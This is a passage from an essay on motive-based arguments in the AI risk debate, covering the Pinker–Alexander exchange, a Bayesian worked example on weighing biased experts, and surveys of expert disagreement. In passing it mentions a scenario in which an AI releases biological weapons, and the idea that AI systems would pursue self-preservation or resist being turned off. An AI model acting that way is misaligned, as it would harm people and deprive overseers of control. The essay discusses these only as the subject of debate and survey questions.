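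Laing defended the accusation by comparing companies that accelerate AI to tobacco companies, whose statements about smoking few people would take at face value. Bouchard pointed out that experts agree on the harm from tobacco and that the industry's shady tactics are well documented. Nobody had to infer that harm from the companies' motives. With AI, the two sides disagree about how large the harm is.

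### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has doubted stories of AI doom in print since 2018. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, co-wrote *AI 2027*. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, writing that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". He also accused Pinker of making or spreading claims that people fear AI only because they are male and that they can't be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles", along with "every other dirty attack he can think of". Whether or not Pinker made or spread the claim about men, it is almost word for word what Bulver's mother told her husband.

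Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined the debate and denied the charge. He wrote that he had never criticised Alexander or called him names, and that he considered Alexander's integrity "inspiring". According to Alexander's summary, Pinker said his main contribution had been reasonable arguments for why AI might not be so dangerous. He stood by the word "preposterous" for most of the doom scenarios, and added that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. That distinction is correct, but Alexander had complained about attacks on a group, and a person can insult a group without naming its members. Pinker also gave his own account of Alexander's state of mind, writing that Alexander was taking criticism of a claim "personally" and sounded like someone defending his honour.

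Alexander did not dispute the remark about honour. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), he called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and admitted that he would enjoy watching him "squirm" on a stage. But he addressed Pinker's arguments first and attacked his honour later in the letter.

Their disagreement about AI risk itself begins with what intelligence is. Pinker thinks doomers treat it as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he needs only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the improvement continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. He adds that mental abilities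 tend to rise together in people, in other animals and across generations of AI models, so it makes sense to speak of general intelligence.

Alexander also reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 they discussed GPT-3's failure to work out that adding one trophy to a table with two makes three. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, and GPT-4 then did. After giving this and similar examples from 2019 and 2023, Alexander writes that Pinker is "just being stubborn". This too explains Pinker's view by his motives, but it follows an argument that he was wrong, which is the order Lewis asked for. That argument covers only how capable AI will become, not whether it would kill everyone.

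Pinker replied at much greater length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It opens with an ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and drones kill the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, quotes Pinker calling such estimates "moods with decimal points". The phrase is a brief motive explanation, since it treats a probability as the report of a feeling. Robbins observes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, which suggests that they disagree more about each other's conduct than about policy.

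### Whether opposed motives cancel out

Accusations about motive also invite counter-accusations, and both sides of the AI risk debate have money behind them. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, September 2026) describes a wave of social media posts that called warnings about AI a paid influence campaign. Johnston answers that industry insiders and political groups were promoting this story, with "less-than-pure motivations" of their own. He also grants that many well-funded groups spread the message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

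A critic can find a motive for almost any position, so finding one does not show which side is right. Nor do the two sides' motives necessarily cancel out. Suppose a homeowner who is about to sell says the house is worth a million, and a neighbour with a vague plan to buy it someday says half that. It would be foolish to assume that their biases are equal and split the difference, or to settle the price by studying the two people without looking at the house.

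The explanations in the AI debate also fit different people. Bengio's fits researchers who have built careers on AI, such as LeCun. It does not fit Pinker, whose life's work in psychology would keep its value if AI turned out to be dangerous. Ng's appeal to commercial incentives fits the heads of AI companies much better than it fits Bengio, who was a university professor when he began his warnings. Some explanations are also easier to test, since outsiders can check lobbying records and salaries but have little way to check whether a researcher is avoiding a painful thought. One explanation may therefore deserve much more belief than another. Several may also be true at once, with sceptics leaning towards comfort and campaigners towards alarm, but that would not settle how large the risk is.

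One proposed remedy is that anyone who explains their opponents' motives should also name their own side's. This makes the accusation less hostile and forces writers to check whether their explanation also fits them. Bengio follows it only in part, because he invites both sides to examine themselves but explains only one side's bias. Ng says he is "strongly pro the AI community, and strongly pro open source". He lists no incentives for playing down the danger, although a company that teaches people to build AI has an obvious one. Barnett went further than either by saying that his own financial stake was larger than his opponent's.

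Confessing one's motives is a limited remedy, because people are likely to confess the ones that are easiest to admit. They may also have motives for believing either side, as Bengio does. Naming one motive for each side can make a strong interest and a weak one look equal. A writer who confesses a bias may still assume that the other side is wrong.

A stricter rule would require the accuser to say which step of an argument the motive has distorted. In the Mechanize thread, for example, the commenter fergusq asked Laing which parts of the essay were motivated reasoning. A good answer would have identified a weak step, perhaps the comparison between gradient descent and a child's upbringing. Readers could then have judged that step without knowing what anyone earned.

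## When a person's motives count as evidence

Lewis's rule suits a reader who can check the sum. Most people who follow the debate about AI cannot judge for themselves whether current methods will lead to human-level AI, or how hard it would be to control. They have to take a researcher's word as evidence, so the researcher's motives are relevant.

An argument is equally good whoever makes it. When an expert gives an opinion without an argument, its value as evidence depends on how much more likely they would be to give it if it were true than if it were false. If they would call the risk negligible in either case, their opinion is no evidence about the risk. A motive can make even an honest person's opinion depend somewhat less on whether it is true.

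A writer's motives can also matter to a reader who follows every step of an argument but doesn't know what the writer left out. In 2026 Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group at Boston University with differing views on AI, wrote that academics and artists whose livelihoods AI threatens often accept weak arguments against it. They complained that critics present facts that are "accurate yet incomplete". They also said that this diagnosis doesn't refute any of the critics' arguments, and they examined those arguments one by one. A reader who suspects a motive has good reason to look for missing evidence, but still has to find it.

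### A worked example

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. A reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk from AI is serious, and asks an unbiased expert. This expert is good but fallible, and would dismiss the risk with probability 0.2 if it were serious and 0.8 if it were not. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the reader's estimate after a dismissal:

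(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2, or 20%

Now suppose the expert has built a career on AI and finds the danger painful to think about. This person would dismiss the risk with probability 0.7 if it were serious and 0.95 if it were not. A dismissal lowers the estimate only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.95), or about 42%. A warning from the same expert raises it to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or about 86%. This is higher than the 80% that an unbiased expert's warning would produce, because someone so reluctant to warn would rarely do it without cause.

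Conversely, an expert who gains attention or funding by warning of the risk might issue a warning with probability 0.95 if the risk were serious and 0.7 if it were not. Their warning would raise the estimate only to about 58%, but their reassurance would lower it to about 14%.

| Expert | Estimate after a dismissal | Estimate after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 20% | 80% |
| Has a motive to dismiss | 42% | 86% |
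| Has a motive to warn | 14% | 58% |

The motivated expert's dismissal still lowers the estimate, if only from 50% to 42%, so it is stronger evidence than the view of a neutral bystander who knows nothing about AI. If an expert would dismiss the risk whatever the facts, the dismissal would leave the estimate at 50%. A dismissal would raise the estimate only if the expert were more likely to dismiss a serious risk than a negligible one. A company hiding a known fault might behave like that. Bengio's mechanism could in principle have the same effect, since a more credible danger is more painful to contemplate, but the pain would have to influence the expert more than all the evidence of danger does.

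People mistake a motive for a refutation because learning about an expert's motive can be a good reason to change an estimate. Suppose a reader puts the risk at 50%, then lowers that to 20% after an expert who seemed unbiased dismisses it. On learning that the expert's career gave them a motive to dismiss the risk, the reader should go back up to 42%. The estimate rises only because the dismissal is now less reassuring, so it can't go above the original 50%. Learning about the motive before hearing the expert's opinion gives the reader no reason to change their estimate.

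Several experts' opinions can also add up, even if each is weak evidence. If five motivated experts dismissed the risk independently, their opinions would together lower the estimate to about 18%, slightly further than one unbiased expert's would. But AI researchers read the same papers, talk to one another and may share the same motive, so five dismissals from them are probably much weaker evidence.

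These estimates depend on the size of the bias, which nobody has measured. If the bias were milder, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.85, a dismissal would lower the estimate to 26%, and the reader could almost ignore the motive. A reader who knows only that a motive exists can't tell whether the right estimate is closer to 26% or 42%.

### What philosophers say about discounting beliefs

Philosophers have asked the same question about a person's own beliefs. People often tell each other that they believe something just because of their upbringing, religion or nationality. In his 2010 paper "You Just Believe That Because…", Roger White doubted that a belief's origin is a special threat to it. He thought that when learning a belief's origin should worry someone, the reason is usually more familiar, such as disagreement among equally well-informed people.

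Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, takes a middle position. Influences of this kind are so common that if they discredited every belief they affected, people would have to give up most of their beliefs. She thinks people should revise a belief when they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that does not rely on the reasoning in dispute. A researcher who learns that a cheerful teacher first drew them into AI has learned very little about whether they are mistaken, but one who learns that they have rejected every unwelcome result in their field, and that most of those results held up, should be somewhat less confident in their judgement of the next unwelcome result.

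Ballantyne's *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) comes closest to Bengio's case because it deals with other people's testimony. Ballantyne uses "debunking" to mean giving someone's testimony less weight on the ground that they are biased. He accepts this if the person really is biased. The difficulty is showing the bias, and he considers four ways to do so.

One way to argue that an opponent is biased is to reason that since my view is correct, my equally able and well-informed opponent must be wrong, and bias must be the explanation. This is very close to Bulverism. Ballantyne rejects it because anyone could use it to dismiss any opponent, including a better-informed one, and never change their mind. Another way is to point to evidence so strong that only bias could explain resisting it, as with members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen photographs of the Earth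 from space. This works, but rarely, and neither side in the AI debate has an argument as strong as those photographs.

A more useful approach starts from a known cause of bias. In an example that Ballantyne borrows from the philosopher David Christensen, a man at a high-school music contest says that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and then turns out to be Aksel's father. A listener can discount his opinion without first assuming that Kirsten was better. But Ballantyne adds that if the father judges such contests professionally and has trained himself not to favour his own students, the listener may no longer have good reason to think him biased. So a critic needs reason to think that the cause distorts judgements of this kind and affects this person, and must also have looked properly for anything that might counteract it.

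Bengio's explanation resembles the case of Aksel's father, except that the possible source of bias is a career rather than a son. A career in AI plausibly affects how researchers judge warnings about AI, though this is much less certain than that fathers favour their children. But scientists can also make a reputation by finding faults in a comfortable consensus, and a professor with tenure can change their mind without losing their job, as Bengio did. A critic's argument from researchers' motives is incomplete if it leaves out these factors.

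The last approach is to start from the premise that I am not biased and conclude that, since one of us is, it must be you. Ballantyne thinks people often reason this way, though they seldom admit it. His main objection to it comes from psychology.

### The bias blind spot

In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross reported that people see bias much more readily in others than in themselves. In the three surveys that made up their first study, people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, than their classmates in a seminar, and than other travellers at an airport. Most people cannot be less biased than most others, so at least some of these ratings must have been wrong.

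In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read a description of how a bias could have affected those ratings, but they insisted that the ratings were accurate and objective. In the final study in *The bias blind spot*, participants called a peer's self-serving explanation of test results biased but considered their own equally self-serving explanation free of bias.

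Ballantyne draws on later research to explain the pattern. People judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases. They also tend to assume that they see the world as it is, and so to conclude that a well-informed person who disagrees must be biased. In a 2005 experiment, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq saw more self-interest in the US president's decision than students who supported it. People also like to think well of themselves. In a survey of college teachers, 94% rated their own work as above average.

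Ballantyne compares people trying to detect their own bias to a pilot at high altitude. Lack of oxygen impairs her reasoning but leaves it feeling normal, so she cannot verify a fuel calculation by redoing it. She needs an oxygen detector, and no such instrument exists for bias. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's own first judgement, but people who try hard to do this sometimes end up more convinced that they were right. He concludes that people should hold many controversial views less firmly, because they cannot discount the other side's disagreement as often as they would like.

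This also limits the value of the self-examination Bengio recommends, since a researcher who sincerely looks for a bias and finds none has not learned much. Ballantyne prefers recusal, in which an editor or dean with a possible bias leaves the decision to somebody else. On AI risk, the people with the least at stake often know the least about the technology, so recusal would exclude much of the relevant expertise.

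### Two self-reports

The first evidence that Bengio's psychological explanation applies to AI researchers is his own change of mind, but that case has a serious confound, because strong new evidence appeared at the same time. That evidence might have changed his mind even if he had held his old view because it was comfortable, and it would have changed his mind in the same months if he had simply been following the evidence. The "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT that TIME reported fits either account.

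People cannot easily tell by introspection whether a motive they had affected their judgement. Ballantyne mentions a partial exception to the rule that biases leave no trace, in which a baseball umpire may remember how hard it was to call his own child out. But even the umpire knows only that he had a motive, not whether it changed his decisions. Similarly, Bengio's report that the thought of catastrophe was painful is good evidence of the pain, but he is inferring that it distorted his earlier judgement. People who have changed their minds may be too ready to find fault with their former selves.

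A second self-report appeared in November 2026. Zarkesh joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and resigned about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). The letter describes a discomfort very like Bengio's. Zarkesh writes that people whose identity rests on altruism find it "extraordinarily uncomfortable" to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh did not appreciate the extent of this "motivated reasoning" until after leaving.

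But the discomfort Zarkesh describes protected a cynical view of competitors, and Zarkesh does not admit to having dismissed the risks of AI. By this account, Anthropic's staff take those risks seriously and justify their work by the thought that less careful companies would otherwise lead the race, which gives them a reason to think badly of their competitors. Zarkesh found that "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". The letter therefore supports the general idea that a threat to someone's self-image can distort their judgement. It also suggests that when a company's staff accept the danger, the bias may affect a different belief, and may even lead them to exaggerate the danger from their rivals.

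Zarkesh also had new evidence. Anthropic had moved from doubting whether it should do research on more capable AI at all to pursuing systems that improve themselves, and it had dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Its competitors had come to share many of its concerns. After resigning, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people outside the company. But someone who has given up a good job also has a motive to believe that leaving was right. In the letter, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with valuable safety research and real sacrifices, which makes the testimony more credible, but it is still one person's account of their own mind.

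### Surveys and studies of disagreement

If having a stake in AI made people dismiss the risk, those with the largest stakes should dismiss it most, but many do not. Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called it risky to race towards AI that builds improved versions of itself, and that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all the companies. In the worked example, a warning from someone with a motive to dismiss the risk is especially strong evidence. But people at AI companies may also gain from warnings, and a reader who does not know whether someone's motives favour warning or dismissal cannot tell whether to give their warning more weight or less.

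Single cases cannot show how common a bias is, so surveys are a better place to look. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports answers from 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1, strong disagreement, to 5, strong agreement. The averages for four of the statements were:

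| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but less likely to agree with the other three statements. With fewer than twenty industry respondents, chance could easily produce differences of this size, so there is no clear sign that working for a company makes people more dismissive. That counts a little against explanations based on money, but not against Bengio's, which is about identity. Safety researchers were far more worried than either group. They may have chosen their field because they were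 worried, or their careers may now depend on the danger being real.

Field's own explanation is lack of knowledge. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, and 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew the subject, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

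These figures do not show that learning about safety research makes people worry. Worried people may read more about it, and a few safety researchers who know the terms and fear the risk could produce much of the correlation. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably also more likely than average to believe in it. Bengio's mechanism would predict the same pattern, because people are unlikely to study a subject they find painful. A survey taken at a single time cannot establish whether people are calm because they don't know the research, or avoid the research because they want to stay calm.

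Field also ran a small experiment, giving each participant one of four short passages at random. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention extinction. None of the passages changed opinions much. Field suggests that people may be defensive, but a short extract may also just be unpersuasive. Detecting a motive would require comparing how people with more and less to lose judge the same passage, but Field did not ask how much of anyone's identity or income depended on AI. About 10% of the 1,090 people contacted by email took part, and those already interested in safety may have been more willing to answer.

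The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, tried a more intensive method. Its summer 2022 forecasting tournament had revealed large disagreements about existential risk between specialists and generalist forecasters. In April and May 2023, it recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They exchanged arguments and looked for near-term events that would change their minds. The institute published its findings in March 2024, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presented the work in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

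The worried participants, all specialists, gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement did not come from a lack of information or exposure to opposing views, because the participants had plenty of both.

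Motivated reasoning would produce this kind of stubbornness, but so would different starting assumptions, and the institute chose these people because they disagreed. The make-up of the two groups is more informative. Most of the sceptics were forecasters with no career in AI to protect, so Bengio's mechanism cannot explain their view. An AI researcher who holds the same view may well hold it for the same reasons. The specialists were the ones whose work might depend on the danger being real.

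The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from a careers advice charity, stressed that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over that period, the median was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the worried. People who give such a figure are not refusing to think about disaster. Still, before 2023 Bengio took comfort in thinking the danger was remote, and someone can calmly accept a frightening conclusion if it applies only to later centuries.
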